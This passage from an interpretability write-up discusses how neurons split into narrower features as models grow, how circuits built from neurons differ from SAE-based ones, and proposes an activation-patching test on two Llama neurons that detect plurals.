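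Splitting also happens with neurons, but it depends on the size of the model rather than the size of the dictionary. When Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger models had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave similarly, a larger model could have several narrow neurons for plurals where a smaller model has one broad neuron.

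Building circuits from neurons therefore avoids the copies that SAEs create but keeps those that the model makes, which may or may not be redundant. To test this for the two Llama neurons, an experimenter could set the layer 17 neuron's activation at "secretaries" to the value it has for the singular form, then check whether the layer 19 neuron still detects a plural. If it does, the two neurons probably get the information separately. If it doesn't, the layer 19 neuron needs information from the layer 17 neuron, and merging them in a diagram would hide a step.
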